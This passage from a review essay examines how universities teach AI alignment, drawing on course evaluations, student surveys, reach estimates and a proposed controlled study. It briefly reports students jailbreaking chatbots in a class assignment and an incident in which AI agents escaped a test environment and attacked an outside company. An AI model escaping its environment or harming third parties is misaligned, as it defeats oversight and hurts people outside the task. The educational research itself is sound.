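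This is candid, but four of the seven guests worked at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The guest list is therefore better evidence that Barak didn't favour his own employer than that he didn't favour the industry's view. His job also helped the class. When students wrote their own rules for a model's behaviour, they discussed them with someone who works on such documents, and Barak said some of their ideas might influence his thinking about future changes.

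Some evidence indicates that the course was more open than the complaint suggests. For the first class, students read an argument that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread slowly, as electricity did, alongside *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves itself and becomes superhuman within five years. Chooi and colleagues record objections to *AI 2027*, including that its predictions were too specific and its timetable too short. In the evaluation, 27 of 29 students said they felt comfortable expressing controversial views. But people who already agree with each other may also feel comfortable, and the one student's complaint could be right even if few others shared it.

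The format would be fairly easy to change. In Princeton's debates, someone has to argue against each paper, whoever the instructor works for. At Harvard, OpenAI's chief economist gave the 2025 lecture on AI's economic effects, but Barak (2026) lists the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones for the same subject in autumn 2026.

### The seven-week course at Shibaura

The Shibaura Institute of Technology's course was much less demanding. Its 35 students did no programming. In a typical session they heard a lecture or guest talk, discussed a topic in small groups for an hour, and presented their conclusions. For the midterm, each group chose a failure, such as a chatbot inventing facts or a system with a badly specified reward, and planned how to test for it and reduce it.

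At the end, the university sent all the students an anonymous questionnaire, and 19 answered. Tan and colleagues report the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of students:

| Goal | Sufficiently achieved | Somewhat achieved | Neutral | Not much achieved | Not at all achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning fundamentals | 13 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Range of applications | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
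| Ethics and safety reasoning | 11 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Sixteen of the 19 students who responded (84%) thought they had at least somewhat achieved the goal on ethics and safety. The figure for the whole class would be 91% if all 16 students who didn't answer had also achieved it, and 46% if none had. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied students were probably more likely to respond.

Tan and colleagues also note that students were about as confident in their safety reasoning as in the technical material, and suggest that teaching the two together helped. But sixteen students gave a positive answer to every question in the table, and sixteen said they were satisfied with the course overall. Students who liked the course and ticked high numbers throughout would produce the same pattern. Tan and colleagues can't separate these explanations because they had no pre-course test, comparison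 group, or independent marking of the final reports.

The written comments are more useful to other instructors. Several students wanted some coding, or at least a live demonstration of a failure, and some wanted fewer guest talks. Tan and colleagues planned to add five-to-eight-minute demonstrations and preparatory videos for students with little machine learning background. One of the seven groups turned its project into a paper for a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, but this is little evidence of how well the other six groups did.

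### A philosophy course for students new to AI

*I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* describes a course from autumn 2023 that was open to students in any subject. The instructor assumed students knew nothing about how AI works and might know little philosophy. The first three weeks introduced AI, machine learning and current models. Students then read about catastrophic risk and how machines might learn values, and about consciousness and duties to future people. They did not reach technical alignment research until week fourteen.

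This course assigned Russell and Norvig, unlike the computer science courses on alignment. Students read pages 1 to 27 in the first week and 27 to 34 in the third. The instructor doesn't name the edition, but these pages fit the fourth, where they cover the argument against fixed objectives and most of the section on risks. Philosophy students may therefore have been assigned an argument that some computer science courses using the same book leave out.

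The instructor published the plan at the start of the term and reported no results. Commenters were mostly encouraging, but one asked whether students would learn that some experts strongly disagree, since nearly all the required readings took a similar view of AI risk. Another suggested adding the AI researcher Yann LeCun as a critic. Barak's student raised a similar concern about a very different reading list.

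Before teaching the subject for the fourth time, the instructor listed ways such a course can fail. Students may conclude that catastrophe is inevitable, so the instructor recommends showing them what researchers and governments can do about it. Students may also be baffled by sudden talk of machines threatening humanity if nobody has explained where current AI came from. Those who like building things may be too excited about the technology to see a problem, and need examples in terms closer to industry's. Some students will say that AI ethics matters more than alignment, and others will treat the course as one more grade and forget it.

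These are mostly predictions, since the instructor says such failures had rarely happened in the course. The enthusiastic builder is probably the most important case for computer science departments, because a required programming course will have many such students, far more than a philosophy elective on AI risk.

### The objection that alignment distracts from present harms

Scholars who teach AI ethics start from harms people already suffer. Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari (2025), in *Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula*, warn that largely unchecked AI in health, surveillance and immigration decisions can worsen inequality and infringe basic rights. Weichert, Dunlap and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Policy Module*, teach students about facial recognition that works less well for some races and for women. They want future engineers to discuss who holds power over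 AI, because marginalised people bear more of the harm.

Their work supports a strong objection to teaching alignment, though neither group makes that argument. A hiring program that rejects qualified women harms real people, and researchers can measure the bias and students can learn to reduce it. A course that uses its few hours of ethics teaching to discuss machines nobody has built leaves those students less prepared for their first job. The word "alignment" may also mislead, because it suggests that the machine has a faulty objective for engineers to correct, when the machine may be doing exactly what a careless employer or an abusive police force wants.

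The philosophy instructor replies that discrimination is a form of misalignment that is already happening, so nobody needs to set ethics against safety. Barak's definition of AI safety in *Thoughts on AI safety* is similarly broad and includes harm to drivers and pedestrians when self-driving cars fail. On this view, the hiring program is a good first example of value alignment because its designers told it to imitate past decisions but didn't tell it that those decisions were unfair.

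That works well when the employer wants to hire fairly but has specified the task badly. It works less well when the employer doesn't care about fairness, because the program is then perfectly aligned with the employer's wishes. To cover that case, an instructor has to ask whose objectives a machine should pursue, as LaCroix does with his example of the bank and the loan applicant. A course that teaches alignment only as getting a model to follow its developer's wishes remains open to the objection.

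The reply also doesn't add teaching time. None of Harvard's thirteen lecture titles mentions bias or discrimination, although the course did cover jobs, emotional dependence on chatbots and surveillance. One student complained that Barak kept mentioning critics of AI's effect on the climate without ever holding a class discussion about it. Another, who came in interested in algorithmic bias and privacy, said the course had made clearer how technical safety research relates to them. A full course has room for both subjects, so an instructor who leaves one out does so by choice. In a single hour the two do compete for time, and a biased hiring program is probably the better example because it can introduce both.

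### Studies that surveyed students before and after

Jayapal and colleagues added ethics to a large graduate machine learning course at the University of Colorado Boulder in spring 2024. For instance, students used a program to predict how employable people seemed from recordings of job interviews, then discussed what would happen if companies used such a program. The researchers invited 86 students to complete a survey in the first and last weeks for bonus points. They received 38 responses to the first survey and 66 to the second, but only 33 students answered both.

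Students' answers to the survey's 28 statements about the ethical design of AI did not change significantly. Some ratings started too high to rise much. In the first week, students' support for considering ethics during design already averaged about 2.5 on a scale from −3 to 3.

Students wrote somewhat better essays in the second survey. Each survey described three AI systems, including a program that picks the ten best applicants for a software job, and asked what concerns the student would raise. The researchers scored the discussion of each issue from 0 to 3. Writing only that privacy is a concern earned 1, and explaining why earned 2. The average score rose from 1.40 to 1.60, and by 0.29 among students who answered both surveys. The 0.29 rise is roughly equivalent to students explaining three in every ten issues they had previously only named. They didn't raise significantly more issues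 than before.

This is better evidence than a satisfaction survey because the students had to write essays. However, the researchers couldn't tell whether anyone had used a chatbot to write them. They also dropped fairness from the analysis because the scorers agreed only about half the time on how deeply the essays discussed it. The study therefore can't show whether students got better at discussing discrimination, one of the course's main topics. It also didn't directly cover the choice of objectives, though it did score human oversight.

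The module that Weichert and colleagues tested at Virginia Tech comes closer to covering alignment. It consisted of three lectures, totaling just under four hours, in a graduate course that satisfies the computer science ethics requirement. Students discussed, in order, technology and power, algorithmic bias, and government and company rules for AI, including how developers align language models.

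The researchers received 44 answers beforehand and 30 afterwards. Answers to six of the 14 statements changed significantly. Worry about the effects of current AI rose from 3.66 to 4.10 out of 5, and agreement that governments and companies should do more to protect society rose from 3.95 to 4.33. But students also became slightly more likely to think that governments already regulate AI adequately.

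Some of these changes may reflect who answered each survey. For example, the share of students planning to follow news about AI regulation rose from 45% to 53%, but the number of students fell from about 20 to about 16. If less interested students skipped the second survey, the averages would rise even if nobody had changed their mind. The researchers also treated the earlier average as exact when comparing the later answers with it, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

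In the assignment that followed, groups of two or three could either jailbreak a model or train an unaligned one to follow an ethical principle. All 18 groups chose the jailbreak. Weichert and colleagues think the other option was too difficult without more technical help. Most groups tried to get a chatbot to swear or to explain how to do something illegal, and some were surprised by how easy or how hard it was. When asked to propose a remedy, many wrote little more than that the model shouldn't have given that response. The students saw first-hand that a model's safeguards can fail, but they didn't practice turning a value into an objective.

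### What a controlled study would need

The reports from Harvard, Shibaura, Colorado and Virginia Tech all lacked a comparison group, so any change could have come from the news, other courses or a term spent using chatbots. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) shows that a randomised study is possible in an ordinary degree, though it covered a different subject. In a compulsory introductory computer science course at a large North American university, the researchers randomly assigned students to one of four lessons on using chatbots to learn, ranging from a brief reminder to an exercise with automated feedback. Students took one test in the first week, another straight after the lesson in week eight, and a third as a bonus question in the final exam about six weeks later.

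An instructor could teach value alignment in the same way. Half the class would spend a lab session finding what a reward function leaves out, and the other half would do an unrelated exercise. Weeks later, everyone would get an exam question with a new faulty objective. Because the course is compulsory, students with no interest in the subject would also answer it.

### From volunteers to ordinary students

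Harvard's students were very different from that group. Chooi was already active in the student safety group. Of the students who wrote up the first class, one had spent part of the summer reading a book on alignment, and another had begun following AI safety after seeing AI solve hard mathematics problems. When students like these say that a course strengthened their wish to work in the field, a department learns very little about how the same lectures would affect someone who needs the credits.

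The students' difficulties are more informative than their enthusiasm. If people who completed a research replication over the summer to get a place still skimmed the longer readings, students in a compulsory course are unlikely to read more. They are also unlikely to cope better with vague instructions and late marking criteria, which motivated students can work around.

The Colorado and Virginia Tech courses are better guides, since their students hadn't signed up specifically for AI safety. Their results were also more modest, with slightly deeper essays in one course and small changes in opinion in the other. But both courses were for graduate students, and neither course's surveys covered the whole class.

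Fourteen Harvard students said they took the course for a departmental requirement and 22 as an elective, and they could tick both. The published evaluation doesn't compare the two groups' ratings, but Harvard already has the data and could learn a little more by doing so. Even the fourteen had to apply for a place, but if they liked the course much less than the others, that would be a warning to any department thinking of making it compulsory.

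## What students know, and how many the courses could have reached

To learn what ordinary computer science students know about value alignment, researchers have to survey students who didn't choose to study it. Several groups have surveyed students about AI since 2024, but they mostly asked for opinions, which don't show whether a student can explain what is wrong with giving an AI a fixed objective.

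### Surveys of computer science students

For *Computer Science Student Attitudes Towards AI Ethics and Policy*, Weichert and Eldardiry surveyed an undergraduate machine learning course at a large American public university in spring 2024. Most of the students were computer science majors in their third or fourth year. Forty-one of the 50 enrolled students answered at least one question, a share of the class that few other surveys of AI teaching have matched. Those who took part received a little extra credit and a chance at a $10 gift card.

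Four in five students agreed that their AI and machine learning courses included discussion of AI ethics. This doesn't show how much they had heard, since a student who remembered one lecture on biased hiring programs could truthfully agree. Only 53% thought their degree gave the subject enough attention, and 52% said their courses had prepared them to discuss and reduce the harms AI can cause.

None of the 24 questions mentioned alignment, loss of control or catastrophic harm. One of the closest questions was whether students worried about the ethical impact of future AI. Weichert and Eldardiry found that 76% did, compared with 58% who worried about the impact of current AI. Those students may have been thinking of unemployment, faked videos or human extinction. A later survey, in autumn 2024, was larger, with 117 undergraduate and graduate students in computer science courses, but it was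 also about attitudes to AI ethics and policy.

The wording of a question can also change how worried students seem. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, a study of 139 students in computer science, data science and other subjects, reports that they expressed much more concern about risks stated concretely than about abstract risks or risks embedded in a scenario. This matters here because instructors usually teach value alignment through scenarios. A student who shows no concern about a cleaning robot with a badly written reward may have judged the risk small or may not have noticed it.

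### Surveys that asked about alignment or extinction

A November 2025 survey by MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025), asked about alignment by name, and 659 undergraduates answered. Fewer than a quarter were working on AI safety or alignment or planned to, compared with about a third of those majoring in electrical engineering and computer science.

That figure is surprisingly high for a specialised research field. Some of these students may have taken alignment to mean training a chatbot to follow instructions, and reporting a plan in a questionnaire takes little commitment. Still, students who plan to work on alignment have at least heard of it. But MIT students are very unlikely to be representative of American computer science students.

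In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) cite a 2024 student association survey in which about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2023 poll of American voters with the same wording, 70% agreed. Someone can understand the argument for the risk and reject it, so the lower figure at Harvard doesn't mean its students knew less.

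Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students in all subjects at China's Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. Only 17% agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64% disagreed. Students also ranked misaligned AI as the least likely of several causes of extinction. But when asked which of AI's risks concerned them most, they gave existential risk the second-highest number of first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. These rankings are compatible because students may think AI is unlikely to end humanity but consider extinction worse than most other things AI might do.

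### Believing the argument and knowing it

Kestin and Soares provide unusually direct evidence that belief is a poor measure of knowledge. In March 2026 they surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard book talk. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys, only four of them undergraduates.

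Before the talk, people who had read a lot about the risk gave about the same probability of disaster as people who had read little. After the talk, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people with little prior familiarity, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and this group's confidence increased the most. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

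A one-hour event can evidently change what newcomers say they believe, at least for a few minutes afterwards. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and they acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker argue for a view may feel pressure to agree. They also did not test whether anyone could explain the argument afterwards, so a department that used their questions to evaluate a lecture on value alignment would be measuring how well it persuaded students.

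Students can also learn the argument and remain unpersuaded. *How my students think about AI*, by an instructor at an American public university who posts online as dvd, describes classes on global politics in spring and summer 2026. Few of the students had a technical background. They did readings and heard lectures on AI risk, and most had nearly finished a project with an AI coding agent. They still broadly agreed that AI would not "go rogue". They found the paperclip machine thought experiment interesting, but thought any system clever enough to turn people into paperclips would also understand that nobody had asked for that.

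This objection is worth working through in class, but it doesn't answer the argument. A machine that understands what its owner meant will act on that understanding only if its objective gives it a reason to. Russell and Norvig's chess machine could know that its opponent disapproved of blackmail and still use it. The students also objected that an AI system can't want anything, because it does nothing until somebody types a prompt. But a program can pursue a bad objective once someone starts it, whether or not we call that wanting.

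These are one instructor's impressions, mostly of the consensus in discussions that students chose to join, and dvd admits to having probably influenced them. They still suggest that hearing about alignment, understanding the argument and accepting it should be measured separately. The same applies to people who work in AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had limited exposure to core safety concepts despite being highly skilled in machine learning, so a student with a good grade in machine learning may not know those concepts either.

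### How many students the dedicated courses could have reached

Nobody counts how many computer science students take a dedicated course on alignment or safety, but a rough calculation can put limits on the number. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Has Highest Increase in Bachelor's Earners* reports that 112,720 Americans earned a bachelor's degree in computer and information sciences in 2022–23, more than twice the 51,696 of nine years earlier. If each student takes at most one dedicated course and numbers stay steady, the share of a graduating class that ever takes one is the number of undergraduates taking one each year divided by the number of degrees awarded each year.

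The low case uses four American courses. Harvard, UC San Diego and UMass taught theirs in the 2025–26 academic year, while Carnegie Mellon's is dated 2025 and could belong to the year before. Harvard's had 65 students. If the other three had 20 each, the total was 125. Assuming a quarter of those students were computer science undergraduates, since most of the courses are for graduate students, the courses reached 31 computer science undergraduates, or about one in every 3,600.

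The high case assumes that most courses have no public record and that there are 40 in all, ten times the number on record, each with 70 computer science undergraduates. They would reach 2,800 students, or 2.5% of a graduating class. Each assumption is generous. Few seminars are as large as Harvard's, and Harvard's own class included graduate students.

The choice of denominator also matters, since "computer and information sciences" includes information technology degrees that few people would call computer science. In the university computing departments that answered the Computing Research Association (CRA) survey in 2025, 112,984 men made up 75.4% of bachelor's students in computer science, so the total was about 150,000. Spread evenly over four years, that is about 37,000 students a year. If all the dedicated courses were in these departments, the share of students who take one before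 graduating would rise to 0.08% in the low case and 7.5% in the high case.

### One lecture in a large course

An instructor could instead give a single lecture on value alignment in the introductory AI course. In a low case, the course has 150 students, two-thirds are computer science undergraduates, and 60% of those undergraduates attend the lecture. In a high case, it has 600 students, 90% are computer science undergraduates, and 90% of those undergraduates attend. By week four, attendance in Pisan's course at Bothell was between 60% and 90%.

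| | Dedicated courses, low | Dedicated courses, high | One lecture, low | One lecture, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of courses | 4 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Students in each | 65 at Harvard, 20 elsewhere | 70 | 150 | 600 |
| Share who are computer science undergraduates | 25% | 100% | 67% | 90% |
| Share of those present | 100% | 100% | 60% | 90% |
| Undergraduates reached | 31 | 2,800 | 60 | 486 |
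| Undergraduates reached per course | 8 | 70 | 60 | 486 |

In both cases, the lecture adds about seven times as many undergraduates as a dedicated course does. One lecture therefore reaches more undergraduates than the four dedicated courses combined in the low case, and six lectures would reach more than the 40 courses combined in the high case.

Muzny and colleagues classed 169 of the institutions they examined as large, meaning that each produces more than 100 computer science graduates a year. If just 50 students per graduating class at each of these institutions took introductory AI, and 60% of them attended a lecture on value alignment, the lecture would reach 5,070 students a year. That is 4.5% of all graduates nationally, well above the high case for dedicated courses.

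A lecture teaches each student much less than a dedicated course does. UMass scheduled 30 hours of classes. A course of that length with 70 students provides 2,100 student-hours of teaching, while a 75-minute lecture to 486 students provides 608. But only part of a dedicated course is about objectives. In Stanford's, Princeton's and HKU's courses the share was 18% to 27%, which would be 378 to 567 of the 2,100 student-hours. So the lecture might still provide more student-hours on value alignment than a course like those, though not more than one like UMass's, where more than half the sessions were on the subject.

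Hours are a crude measure, because students who spend weeks on a project probably remember more than those who attend a one-hour lecture. If 90% of the 2,800 students taking dedicated courses in the high case could still explain the argument a year later, that would be 2,520 people. To match them, about half of the 5,070 who attended the lectures would have to remember it, which may be too much to expect of one lecture with no exam question or assignment. But the true number of students in dedicated courses seems likely to be near the low case, and then a much smaller share of the lecture audience would have to remember the argument.

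### Other ways students learn about alignment

Teaching doesn't account for everything students know. At MIT, more than half of undergraduates major in electrical engineering and computer science, and The Tech's respondents broadly matched the student body. The third of those majors who were working on safety or alignment, or planned to, would therefore be about 110 respondents. That is more than the number of places in Harvard's course, which MIT students could apply to join. Most of these respondents must have become interested in some other way, perhaps through another class, a research project or a friend.

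Students could also have learned about AI safety through student groups. MAIA's reading group at MIT has no homework, so it is easier to fit around a degree than a graduate course. A group that took 30 people each term would teach 60 a year, nearly as many as Harvard's class. Students anywhere can also apply to open online courses, such as those run by BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that teaches AI safety. Adding up enrolments would overstate the number of computer science students reached, because online participants may be working professionals or live in other countries, and some students will do both a reading group and a university course.

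Chatbots are available to nearly everyone. When The Tech asked MIT undergraduates how often they used language models, almost half of those who answered said every day, and more than 80% of undergraduates used them for studying and explaining course material. A student whose program learns to exploit its reward can ask a chatbot why. The answer may well include the term "reward hacking", so the student could learn about it without any syllabus recording the lesson.

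Students seem to learn less from news coverage than one might expect. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment during a hacking evaluation and attacked the company Hugging Face. None of the students in dvd's summer class had heard of it. When dvd described it, they said that OpenAI had told a model to do some hacking and it had done some hacking. A computer science class might have known more. The example suggests that even a widely reported incident may not teach students much about objectives unless someone explains what the agents had been asked to do.

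The surveys can't separate these influences, and none has a baseline from before the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig. If students in 2026 turned out to know the argument about fixed objectives well, they could have learned it from the book, their lecturers, a podcast or a chatbot.

### A study that could separate the causes

Weichert and Eldardiry suggest giving their questionnaire, which took students about two minutes, at the start and end of an AI ethics course. That would show whether students' perceptions changed, but not whether the course taught them anything they would otherwise have missed.

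To find that out, researchers could recruit introductory AI classes at several universities in the same term and randomly assign them to two groups. Classes in one group would all get the same material, consisting of the argument from Russell and Norvig's first chapter, the hotel example, and a short assignment with a faulty reward. The other group would spend the same time on another topic, such as faster search. If instructors chose the topic, the enthusiasts would pick alignment, and their students might learn more whatever the material. Comparing this year's class with last year's would also be unreliable, because the later students would have seen different news and used better chatbots.

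Everyone would take a short written test in the first week, in the last week and a year later, in a supervised room without a chatbot. The questions should present new cases rather than require a definition of alignment, since a student who had learned only how developers train chatbots could give a respectable definition. Students might read the reward function for a delivery robot and name something the owner would care about that the function leaves out. They might also explain what a machine would do if it understood its owner's wishes perfectly but had been trained to maximise something else, which would test the point that dvd's students missed. Markers shouldn't know which group a student was in, and they should give full marks to someone who understands the argument and thinks the danger is exaggerated.

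Suppose correct answers rose from 20% to 45% in classes with the alignment material and from 20% to 30% in classes without it. The 10-point rise in the second group would reflect everything else, including news, chatbots, the rest of the course and practice at the test. The material would therefore account for 15 of the 25 points gained in the first group, but researchers who had tested only that group would have credited it with all 25.

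If researchers could assign students individually, they would need about 160 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 45% at the usual 5% significance level. But students in the same class tend to have similar scores because they share a teacher and talk to each other. With classes of 50, and 5% of the variation in scores lying between classes, each group would need about 3.45 times as many students, or roughly 550. That means at least 12 classes in each group and some 1,200 students in total. This is large for an education study but feasible, since the teaching takes only a few hours and the test perhaps twenty minutes.

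This design would separate the course's effect from everything else, but it wouldn't separate the effects of news, chatbots and reading groups from one another. Asking students in the first week which of these they had used would help only a little, because those most interested in AI probably use all of them. A reading group or course with too many applicants could choose among the qualified ones by lottery and later test both those who got a place and those who didn't. Far more people were interested in Harvard's 2025 course than it could take, and a lottery among the applicants who passed Homework Zero would have provided a comparison group with almost no extra effort.
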